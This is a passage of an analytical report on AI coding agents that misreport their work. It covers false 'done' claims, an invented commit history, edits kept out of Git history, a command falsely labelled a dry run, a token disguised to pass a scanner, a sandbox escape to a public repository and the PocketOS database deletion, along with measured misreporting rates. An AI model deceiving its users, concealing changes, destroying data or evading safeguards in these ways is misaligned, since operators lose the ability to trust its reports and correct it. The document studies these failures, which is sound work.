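The same gap appears in work that involves no push. In case r5260, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and ran a startup test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. In case r7419, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the high-severity and critical findings. The agent did make the edit, but the search page always sent its own limit of 100, so the new default never applied. Someone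 who trusted that report could have mistaken the first 100 findings for the complete list.

However, agents can't reasonably be expected to check every statement separately. In report n120, discussed by Yang and colleagues, an agent said that the command `npm install` had generated a file called `package-lock.json`, but never looked to see whether the file was there. The file had not existed before, and the command had succeeded in the same folder. An automated checker the researchers had built flagged the claim, but they accepted it because the command normally creates that file. The agent in n120 had seen the relevant starting conditions, whereas the agent in r4055 relied on a rule that applies only to open pull requests, and the pull request in that case had closed.

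These comparisons show how the claim differed from the evidence, but not why the agent made it. The agent in r6748 might have written "Done" even if it had run no tests, because it had reached the end of its list of steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward answers that sound complete more readily than accurate reports, but nobody has tested this on these cases. Operators can still see which check was missing without knowing the cause.

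Yang and colleagues propose that a report should include the version it covers, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. For the plugin, they suggest reporting that it had started with a mock client but that startup in OpenCode still needed checking. This would let the user know what had worked and what to do next. They add that nobody has yet tested whether such reports would change readers' decisions.

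### Why a false status does more harm on a shared system

When an agent works on one person's machine, the person who reads its report is usually the one who tries the result. The user in r5260 retried the plugin at once and saw it hang. On a shared system, the reader may tell people who never saw the session that the change is live. A support team may then tell customers that a bug is gone, or a colleague may start work that depends on the fix. These people know only that someone said the change is live, and they may not know that the claim came from an agent.

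An agent that resumes a long task in a new session also relies on notes about what earlier sessions achieved, as Yang and colleagues point out. A false claim in those notes may not be checked again, because the next developer or agent reads the notes instead of retracing the work. In case r4162, an agent added four task files to six existing ones and reported fourteen pending tasks instead of ten. The wrong total was also in the project file `STATE.md`. The user happened to ask how the number had jumped from 6 to 14. The agent then had to correct the file as well as what it had said in the conversation. The file correction had to go through a pull request, and the user had to download the updated main branch.

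A false deployment status can spread the same way a miscounted list can, but it is more serious and harder to correct. If three teams have read that a fix is live, a correction in the original session won't reach them. Someone has to find out who read the false status and what they did because of it.

Shared systems also change while the agent works. In r4055, somebody merged the pull request before the agent created its fix, and the agent's account did not reflect the merge. On a private machine, fewer changes happen without the user's knowledge.

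False claims may, however, be easier to catch on shared systems, which tend to have better monitoring than a private laptop and may have several people watching them. The pull request page in r6748 showed the conflicts to anyone who opened it. In another SWE-chat case, r4130, an agent pushed a fix for a build that was failing on Windows, and after further repairs the user could see and reply that it was "still failing in CI", the project's shared automated checks. Gupta had no similar display to warn him before the files were gone.

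This advantage depends on whether the display would look different if the claim were false. A conflict warning remains until someone resolves the conflict. A dashboard that shows only whether a service is up would have been green throughout r4587, and a pull request marked as merged would have looked finished in r4055. A working but outdated version, or a fix left on a forgotten branch, may cause no symptoms until the original problem returns.

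In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and created several duplicate services, without warning the developer about the price. The setup appeared to work, so nobody had a reason to look at it again until six months later, when the developer got a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The agent is not known to have made a false statement about the setup, so this was not a misreport, but it shows how long a problem without symptoms can last.

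The argument about other people and later agents is still partly a prediction. Yang and colleagues do not report that anyone outside the session acted on the false status in r4587, r4055 or r6748, and they leave it to future research to measure how often such claims carry over into later work. All three cases entered the study because a user caught the error, so a false status that nobody challenged would not have been included.

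## Invented evidence and hidden changes

The agent in r6748 pushed to the wrong repository, but the pull request still showed conflicts, so the evidence of its mistake was there to find. A reviewer has a harder job when an agent invents evidence for its report or makes a change that doesn't show up where people would look for it.

### How they differ from a false statement

Suppose a payment service fails and the operator asks the agent whether it changed the settings. If the agent did and says no, it has made a false statement, which the operator can check against the history of the settings file. If it also cites nonexistent commits in which a colleague changed the settings, it has invented evidence. If it edited the file without leaving a trace in the history, it has hidden a change, even if it said nothing false.

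Al Hasan and Biswas distinguish between the first two in a similar way. They call a false claim fabrication when the agent also forges support for it, such as a fake terminal log. The forgery can be as small as a label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives an example. Anthropic shared this model with selected partners instead of releasing it generally. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are short programs that automate steps in office software. It used them anyway and labelled its script as macro-free. A person reading the script would have seen the macros, but a program that checked only the label would have passed it.

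Real measurements can also mislead. In another episode that Anthropic describes, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually low time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. The stable median in its notes was about 7.58 microseconds, so the apparent 1.4 percent gain was luck. The model had not fabricated any measurements, and its notes described the result as a lucky measurement of the same code. A reviewer who read the notes would have found the problem in a minute or two.

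That reviewer could rely on the notes because nobody had tampered with them. Forged evidence and hidden changes matter more than false statements for excluding an agent because they can damage the material a reviewer would check. A forged history that names a colleague could lead the operator to revoke the colleague's credential and leave the agent's in place. If the history omits a change, the operator might undo everything it lists, see a clean result and restore the agent's access while the hidden change is still in effect.

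Once one case is proven, the operator can also no longer rely on any entry that the agent could have written or removed, so the review has to expand to cover everything the agent could reach during that time. The obvious remedy is to keep a record that the agent cannot alter.

Some forged evidence doesn't do this kind of damage, however. If a fake log appears only in the conversation, the real log is unchanged, and an operator who opens it will see the difference. The operator therefore has to find out where the forgery is before deciding how much of the record to distrust.

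### The commit history that did not exist

In one of the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent's change caused a crash in code that reads JSON. The agent then produced a false Git commit history that put the blame for its changes elsewhere.

The case could have taken two forms, which call for different checks. If the agent only described the commits in the conversation, the user could refute its account by listing the project's real commits. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, so an invented identifier matches nothing in the repository. Detail makes a false history more convincing, but it also gives the user more to look up, so a commit with a name, a date and an identifier is easier to disprove than a claim that somebody else made the change.

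If the agent wrote the false history into the repository, the same command would show it as genuine. Git accepts whatever author name and date the machine making the commit supplies, so the user would need another source to check the history, such as a colleague's older copy of the project or the hosting service's log of who pushed what. Anyone who used the repository later would also get the false entries until somebody removed them.

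The agent probably only described the history in the conversation. Al Hasan and Biswas write that it "hallucinated" the commits, a word normally used for text a model generates, and they mention no damage to the repository's real history. But they also give the case as an example of their second-highest severity level, for failures that are recoverable but need extensive manual work. A corrupted repository would fit that level, although the crash alone might have needed that much repair.

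It is also unclear why the agent produced the history. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the purpose as deflecting blame in one place and concealing errors in another, though they do not use such labels as claims about intent. The user could observe only that the history did not match the project and pointed away from the agent. An agent that had lost track of its own edits might produce the same thing when asked who had changed the code.

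The case is a slightly awkward fit for their definition of fabrication, which is forging evidence to simulate the completion of a task. Here the forged evidence concerned responsibility for a fault. This is arguably worse for an operator, because fake proof that a task is finished tends to be discovered when somebody uses the result, whereas running the program later would not reveal that the wrong person was blamed.

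### Concealment during internal use at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In one internal session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and kept those edits out of the Git history. Anthropic reports that the model left a code comment giving the innocent reason of keeping later file comparisons clean.

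Anthropic calls the reason technically plausible. Developers do keep temporary changes out of a project's history, and a reviewer who found only the comment might have accepted it. The agent also lacked permission to make the edit, which is harder to excuse but doesn't prove that it was trying to hide the change.

Anthropic's researchers looked for evidence of concealment in the model's internal activity. They tracked patterns they had linked to particular concepts and used a tool that turns internal activity into words. As the model ran its cleanup commands, patterns linked to strategic manipulation were active, and the tool's output described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic concludes that the early versions involved in such episodes were aware that their actions were deceptive.

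This is better evidence than the model's comment, because the model did not write it for a reader. But it is only reliable if Anthropic labelled the patterns correctly, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without access to the model's internals. An ordinary operator, with only the transcript and the comment, would know that the change was missing from the history, but would have to decide about access without knowing why.

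The same method gave a more mixed result in a second session, which suggests that it does not find deception everywhere. The model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying patterns were active when it wrote the search, so the leak looks like an accident. They appeared afterwards, as the model used the answer without disclosing the leak and presented its result in a way meant to avoid suspicion.

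Anthropic gives two versions of what seems to be this same episode. In the detailed version, the model submitted the leaked value as its answer. In the summary, it tried to solve the question independently and reasoned that its answer should not be too accurate. Both involve concealment, but a reviewer deciding whether to discard the result would need the transcript to find out which is right.

Two further cases came from automated monitoring of internal use:

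- An agent with instructions to take only read-only actions needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub. It labelled its command a dry run, meaning a rehearsal that changes nothing, but the command would have posted the comment. The system denied the command, and the agent then said that it had been an accident.
- When asked to look for security flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws themselves and then presented them as if they had been there from the start. This happened only in a sandbox, and Anthropic never saw the model try it in software that was in actual use.

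The agent's explanation in the GitHub case is hard to believe, since a command that posts a comment by accident would not normally come with a note saying that it posts nothing. Anthropic also says the agent needed information that only a real post could provide, which makes it less likely, though still conceivable, that the agent meant to write a dry run and wrote a working command by mistake.

The inserted flaws are the clearest example of forged evidence in the code under review. A reviewer who checked the agent's report against the code would have found the flaw where the agent said it was. The reviewer would have had to compare the code with an earlier copy to learn that the agent had put it there.

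Anthropic also describes a case in which a model made a false statement but did not change the underlying record. The model told a user that a training run had finished and had processed 100 percent of its target. When the user doubted this, the model reread the figure and found that it was the target, not the progress so far. Rereading was enough to correct the report because nobody had altered the figure.

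None of these cases clearly meets the three conditions for a misreport of an action on a shared resource. The system blocked the GitHub comment, the inserted flaws stayed in a sandbox, and Anthropic does not say whether other people depended on the files in the first session or on the training run. The cases show what agents did when they had access, but not concealed damage to a live system.

### How rare Anthropic found it

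Anthropic published several rates for its early versions. All of them are upper limits, and they use different units.

| What Anthropic measured | Reported limit | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the model seemed to recognize as disallowed and then tried to conceal | 0.001 percent of interactions | Fewer than 10 |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour, including the false dry run and the inserted flaws | 0.0002 percent of completions | Fewer than 2 |
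| Clear cover-ups | One in a million Claude Code transcripts | Fewer than 1 |

A completion is a single response from the model, and a transcript covers a session that may contain many completions, so the rows can't be added or compared directly. They also can't be converted into a number of cases, because Anthropic doesn't say how many interactions it monitored. It does report "a few dozen significant incidents" of all kinds during internal use, most of which presumably involved no concealment.

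The figures include only the cases that the monitoring detected. Anthropic says that none of the detected attempts to get around restrictions were subtle, which could mean either that there were no subtle attempts or that the monitoring missed them. This uncertainty matters most for concealment, because successful concealment is hard to detect. Anthropic also warns that the rate may be higher in settings where the opportunity to cover something up is more obvious.

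Before internal use, Anthropic kept the model out of agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The group found that this early version tended to misrepresent its work by claiming steps it had not completed or making up inputs, and that its competence made this harder to spot in transcripts. The most serious behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, partly because the tests did not reproduce the long sessions in which it occurred.

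Anthropic says it found no clear cover-ups by the final version of the model. It changed the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, so an improvement is plausible. It still urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Following that advice means keeping the agent out of some systems from the start, regardless of what it would later say about its work.

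### A disguised action with an open account

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents from internal use but documents no false account. In the closest case, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected an access token in the model's first attempt and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token to get past the scanner. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to circumvent the scanner.

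Anthropic describes a similar attempt by a less candid agent. A safeguard in Claude Code stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then made a disguised second attempt, which the safeguard also stopped.

In both cases the agent hid an action from an automated control. But OpenAI's model gave its user a true account in its comments, so the user could have stopped the session if they were reading them. In a session that runs for days, the user may well not have been. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like this one, even though the agent had been open about what it was doing.

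### What developers and users can each see

Anthropic and OpenAI can compare an agent's messages with complete session logs, and Anthropic can also examine the model's internal activity. Neither company has published the complete logs behind these episodes. Anthropic chose some of its examples, including the training run and the repeated measurements, partly because they were easy to share, and it removed some details from the training run example. It used Claude to find these examples and write the summaries, which people then checked.

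Both companies had reasons to leave out embarrassing episodes, so the ones they published are fairly credible. Their reassuring claims need more caution because outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic attributes all the most severe incidents to earlier versions. OpenAI says its new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions when it replayed past situations, but it doesn't say how many there were or how many the safeguards missed.

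The user with the false commit history, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to publish and could compare the agent's account with their own project. But a user normally can't examine the internal activity that Anthropic relied on, and a bug report may leave out the instructions that led to the failure. If the agent succeeds in keeping a change out of the history, the user may have nothing to report, so public complaints probably underrepresent hidden changes even more than they do forged evidence.

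In OpenAI's other main incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Instead, it got around the sandbox and opened a pull request in the contest's public GitHub repository. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

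Those participants could see what the agent had published and when, and OpenAI could not erase that from their work. Nothing public showed that the agent had broken an instruction until OpenAI described it. OpenAI does not report what the agent told its user about the pull request, and the public repository cannot show it.

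## Admissions after the damage, and whether a false account is a lie

Some agents destroy data and then describe what they did more or less correctly. One deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. When the company's founder asked it why, the agent admitted the deletion at length, and the press called the answer a confession. The agent doesn't deny anything in the published messages. The case is a useful contrast with Replit's and raises the question of how reliable an admission is as evidence.

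### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He wrote that the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

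The agent needed a credential to do this, and it found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The API required no confirmation. By Crane's account, deleting the volume, which held the production database, took nine seconds.

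Crane believed the volume's backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy he could use was three months old. Restoring it got his customers working again, but without the reservations and accounts created since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

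OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's complaint that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He doesn't say how long the service was down, and it was already running on the old copy when he wrote.

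Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes an April 27 post in which Crane passes on the news from Railway's chief executive. Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and writes that the customer has all its data again. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, but he doesn't say which copies it used. The widely repeated claim that the agent destroyed the database and all its backups turned out to be wrong, at least as far as recovery was concerned.

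Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so is not fully reliable. The warning applies more to the agent's reasons than to the events. Railway received the request, and Abdelwahab confirms the command, the token on the user's machine and the fact that this was a production volume. Railway had little to gain from confirming these facts, since its own API had allowed the deletion. But it couldn't see why the agent had sent the request. When Abdelwahab writes that the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, he is presumably relying on Crane.

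### What the agent had been asked to do

Reports disagree about what task the agent was doing. Crane mentions only a routine task in staging, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) follows him. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* describes it as a minor issue in staging. In The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the task was to fix the credential mismatch. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) differs most, saying the agent was carrying out "routine infrastructure optimisation" and misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources".

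The agent told Crane, "you never asked me to delete anything." If somebody had told it to clean up unused resources, that statement would be misleading at best, since cleaning up usually means deleting something. Business Today quotes the statement without addressing the conflict.

Crane's version is the most credible because he was there and neither the optimisation nor the clean-up command appears in his post. Business Today also lists admissions that are missing from the answer it reproduces, such as ignoring a warning in the prompt. Still, Crane had an interest in making the task sound harmless, and his post doesn't include the original prompt, which would settle the matter.

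### Whether the agent said anything false

The agent's answer began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* takes to be one of the agent's instructions. The agent wrote that it had guessed "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". It had neither checked whether the environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. It then quoted a rule about Git and listed four failings under the words "I violated every principle I was given".

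No published record contradicts what the agent said about the deletion, but parts of its answer are imprecise. The rule it quoted forbids destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a shared history, unless the user asks for them. The agent sent a web request to a hosting company, so it broke the purpose of the rule but not its wording. Its claim to have broken "every principle" is almost certainly an exaggeration, because it quoted only two instructions and a coding agent normally has many more. Two of the four failings, not understanding the action and not reading the documentation, don't correspond to either instruction. Crane nevertheless presents the answer as a list of the agent's safety rules and an admission that it broke them all.

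The agent also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". It was comparing kinds of commands to explain why a rule about Git should have stopped it here, so the statement is hard to count as a misreport. It would be false if it referred to this particular deletion, since Railway later recovered the data.

Railway had described such deletions in the same way. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer who had deleted the wrong volume on April 13 asked whether Railway could recover it. An employee replied that the command performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and cited the API documentation. The reply's exact date is uncertain, but it describes the API as it worked before Railway added a 48-hour period for undoing deletions, which it did after the PocketOS incident. Railway therefore seems to have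 called such data unrecoverable before the agent or Crane did. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", although the company's documentation described exactly that behaviour.

Crane was more careful than many who retold his story. He wrote that the recent backups were gone, but left open whether Railway could recover the data from its own infrastructure. In the Replit case, the agent told the user that recovery was impossible. At PocketOS, a user who ignored the agent and read the manual would have formed much the same false belief.

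The most serious problem with the agent's answer is that, in the text Crane reproduces, the agent never mentions the token, a credential it took from an unrelated file, though it explains at length which checks it skipped. Crane must have learned about the token some other way, perhaps from the commands in the session. An operator who had only the answer might have written a stricter rule against guessing and left the token where it was.

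### Agents that reported damage before anyone asked

Crane had to ask for an explanation, but in a case from July 2026 the agent reportedly announced the damage itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to July 28 and attributes the account to a developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's live database, which was hosted by the company Supabase. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news story, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that the agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision.

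The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To work out what a database should look like, older versions of Prisma replay its past changes in a scratch copy called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking, because it isn't supposed to hold anything important. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated list of changes that Prisma replayed didn't include them.

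Antipov reports that the agent's routine progress messages changed a few minutes later. The agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that the database was destroyed, that the agent itself was to blame, and that it had to tell the developer at once. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The agent was right about the loss, but its acceptance of blame is harder to assess. Antipov attributes the accident partly to the agent's error and partly to the unrestricted access the developer had given it. Madden, who was promoting a new version of Prisma that doesn't use a shadow database, calls such losses "tool failures". All three explanations could be true, and the agent's admission doesn't help to decide how much weight to give each.

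Another agent made a similar announcement after deleting files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer had asked a Claude Code agent to repair some software using copies and to leave the working files alone. One of the test folders contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations. The agent's clean-up followed the junctions to the working files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, and wrote, "I broke something."

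These files were on the developer's own computer, so the case falls outside the definition of a misreport whether or not the account was true. But the warning was useful, because Git could still list thousands of the deleted files by name but could no longer recover their contents. A developer who checked the list might have thought the files were safe.

In both cases the agent apparently stopped, which counts against Abdelwahab's generalisation that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. The evidence for each case is one developer's Reddit post, and TechRadar reports that the post about the 48,218 files is no longer online. A screenshot of an agent admitting a mistake also spreads more easily than a dull report of a failed command, so the cases are no guide to how often agents volunteer such information.

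An unprompted announcement is somewhat better evidence than an answer to an accusation, because the agent can't have just accepted the user's version of events. Before it announced the loss, the Opus 5 agent had also said it would check for damage. If it did, that check is a better reason to believe the announcement than its apology.

### What an explanation written afterwards can show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the model behind it received his question and the conversation so far, which would normally have included the agent's instructions and the command it had run. The model could copy both, so those parts of its answer are likely to be accurate, but anyone who has the session can read the originals.

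The agent's reason is different because the session may contain no record of it. If the agent wrote out its reasoning before it sent the request, an investigator can read it there. If it didn't, the model has to produce an explanation that fits the rest of the conversation. In the PocketOS case, guessing was an easy explanation to give, since the instructions forbade it, something had gone badly wrong, and the user wanted to know why.

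"I guessed" may well be true. But if the agent had looked up the volume, misread a label and concluded that the volume belonged to staging, it might easily have given the same answer to the same question in the same conversation. We therefore can't tell from the admission whether the agent guessed or misread the label, and the two errors need different repairs.

Gizmodo goes further and argues that a chatbot can't confess to anything. Its author asks how anyone who had just watched the agent take part in a major mistake could expect it to assign blame accurately. He adds that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. That inference is doubtful, because grovelling is no more evidence against the user than against the agent. But it is reasonable to ignore the tone and check each factual statement separately.

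The same distinction applies to the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" in response to empty queries, as Fortune reports. If the queries did come back empty, an operator can test what the agent does when another query returns nothing. Nobody can test whether it panicked, and the word may mislead. Panic in a person passes, so a user might expect the agent to behave better once it is calm, but another empty result could prompt the same command.

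The PocketOS agent listed its failings after the deletion, with the rules in front of it and a user asking why it had deleted his data. The list therefore can't show what role the rules played when the agent sent the request, although it seems to show that the agent had them in view and overrode them. Crane was right to conclude that Cursor's rules and his own project's rules had both failed, but the deletion already showed that.

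### Experiments on how models explain themselves

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with what happened inside the model. The researchers traced one path that estimated the approximate size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, the correct sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method people learn at school, not the one the researchers had traced.

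An agent that explains a deletion may be doing something similar. People have written a lot about their own mistakes, often saying they guessed or panicked. A model trained on such text can produce a familiar explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the command.

Text that a model writes before it acts doesn't have the timing problem of a later explanation, but it can also leave out the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. So a failed test may have affected what an agent did even if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

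Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment closer to an operator's questioning. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also planted the matching concept in the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and could make up a reason for it. Its answers seem to have depended on its earlier internal state, not just on the text of the conversation, but Lindsey could make them false by altering that state.

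In another of Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept about 20 percent of the time. Models' reports about themselves are therefore sometimes informative, but unreliable. These experiments used short, artificial tasks and models older than those in the 2026 incidents, and newer models may do better. But the hidden edits described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview suggest the problem persists, because the reason the model gave in a code comment didn't match what researchers inferred from its internal activity.

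### Three ways to arrive at a false account

An agent may give a false account because it misread evidence, guessed without checking, or contradicted what it had seen. The false revert in GitHub issue #8549, where the agent claimed that `git diff` showed no changes, could fit any of these. The table shows what a transcript would contain in each case.

| Reading | What the transcript would show before the claim | What would remain uncertain |
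|---|---|---|
| Misread evidence | `git diff` ran and printed nothing, perhaps because the edit was already committed | Whether the agent had information showing that the command didn't cover the edit |
| Unchecked guess | The agent never ran `git diff` after the supposed revert | Whether it had any other basis for the claim |
| Statement against what it had seen | `git diff` ran and listed the edit | Whether the model still had that output when it wrote the claim |

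An investigator needs a transcript with no tool calls missing to show that the agent guessed. Showing that it contradicted what it had seen requires knowing what text the model received when it wrote the false message. In a long session, that text may no longer include a test failure that the user can still see by scrolling up, so the investigator would need the exact prompt behind the message as well as the visible conversation.

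The known cases fall under all three readings, some more clearly than others. The Anthropic model that wrongly reported a training run as finished had misread a figure. The Replit agent's claims about rollback look most like a guess, since it reportedly lacked the right documentation, but they would look worse if its prompt turned out to include a list of saved versions. The false test results that Lemkin alleged can't be classified without the test output. The early version of Mythos Preview that labelled a working command a dry run is the best candidate for a statement that contradicted what the agent had seen, because it had written both the label and the command.

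Even a direct contradiction isn't proof of intent, because a model can generate a sentence that ignores a line of output in a long prompt. An investigator could rerun the session many times from just before the false statement, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent reports a failed test accurately when the user asks neutrally, but claims success when the user has threatened to cancel the project. The claim would then depend on what the user wanted to hear, which would be much stronger evidence of intent than one false sentence.

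Such a test could also check Lemkin's theory that Claude "lies" to make users happy. It would take many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The investigator would also need the same version of the model and the saved session. An operator could still run a rougher test on a copy of the project.

### The case for and against "lied"

There is a reasonable case for saying that agents lie, although the traditional definition of lying depends on belief and intent. The word is plain, and a user who reads that an agent lied about a backup will probably check the next claim about a backup. "Hallucinated" can make the same event sound like a harmless quirk, which benefits the company that sells the agent.

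Calling a false account a lie doesn't have to imply that the agent has an inner life like a person's. People say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps them predict its moves. If an agent regularly reports success after seeing a failure, mostly when the truth would displease the user, then saying that it lies would also help predict what it will do. Anyone who rules out the word in every case would also have to explain away Anthropic's conclusion, from internal evidence, that early versions of Mythos Preview were aware that some of their actions were deceptive.

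But this argument depends on a pattern, and the public record usually contains a single statement without the output that came before it. The Replit agent's claims about rollback fit the argument especially badly because they were bad news for the user. Little in the PocketOS case could be called a lie, since no one has shown that the agent gave a false account of what it did.

Another objection is that "lied" covers failures that need different fixes. An agent that guesses about backups may stop guessing once it can look them up, but more information may not help an agent that saw a test fail and still reported success.

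People who think of false accounts as lies may also give too much credit to a confession. Crane described the PocketOS answer as "the agent on the record, in writing", as if it were a witness statement. Lemkin was less consistent. In a post quoted by Fortune, he wrote that he understood Replit was a tool with flaws, then asked how anyone could use it in production if it "ignores all orders", which is how one would describe a disobedient person. Users of coding agents seem to need to talk about them both as tools and as people.

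The published evidence supports calling the Replit agent's claims about rollback false, but not calling them lies. An operator deciding whether to act on a statement only needs to know that it is false. Intent matters more when the operator is deciding whether to restore the agent's access, because an agent that misread one label may need only a clearer label, but an agent that contradicts what it has seen may do so again with a different database.

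## How often coding agents misreport their work

Users exposed the false reports about deployments and pull requests by challenging them, so those cases can't show what share of reports contain a false claim. In 2026, researchers published several rates, ranging from 3% to almost 76%. The range is wide partly because agents behave differently in different settings and partly because each group of researchers used a different denominator.

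### Reports chosen without a complaint

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how likely an agent's report is to contain something wrong. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one complete report from each session that had one. After removing reports that weren't about work and some that they couldn't classify, they had 435. One author labeled the reports by comparing them with the conversation and tool output that preceded them, and another verified the labels.

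They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 percent). A hundred of these reports contained at least two, and 57 contained at least three.

"Unfaithful" includes unsupported claims, some of which may have been true. The share of reports with a claim that the records contradicted is therefore probably lower than 37 percent, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 162 reports contained one. They also couldn't settle some claims because evidence was missing, and they kept those reports in the total, so they may have missed some unfaithful ones.

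The percentage also gives every error the same weight. One report's counting error left its comparison of directories usable, but it counts as much as a false claim that a security fix is live.

With 435 reports, chance could move the result by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The choice of sessions is a bigger worry, because SWE-chat contains only sessions that developers agreed to log publicly, and work they abandoned may have left no log. Claude models produced 94.9 percent of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, so the result mostly describes one company's models. Yang and colleagues also took only one report from each session, so reports in long sessions were less likely to be selected. They say 37.24 percent describes their sample and warn against reading it as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

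An audit of agents in a test environment produced a lower figure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested five models as coding agents on the same 25 tasks: building new agents, adding features to existing ones, and improving an agent's score on a benchmark. For the building and score-improving tasks, the researchers compared each final report with the agent's recorded actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. These records contradicted nine of the 61 final reports, or about 15 percent. Another 14 runs ended without a final report.

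Wang and colleagues used a stricter test than Yang and colleagues. They counted a report as wrong only if the records contradicted it, not merely because the work later failed hidden test cases. This may explain much of the gap between 15 and 37 percent, though the tasks and models also differed.

### Reports that developers disputed

Tang and colleagues had far more data but could detect only the problems that developers objected to. They combined SWE-chat with a larger collection of chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories, giving them 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to list episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, then used it again to review the list. The review removed almost half, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93 percent as genuine.

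Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 percent of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, the agent claimed success too early, for example by saying that an upload, test or deployment had worked when the next message showed that it hadn't. Only breaking a rule the developer had set (38.33 percent) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95 percent) were more common. GPT-5.4 also assigned these labels, which matched the experts' 84 percent of the time.

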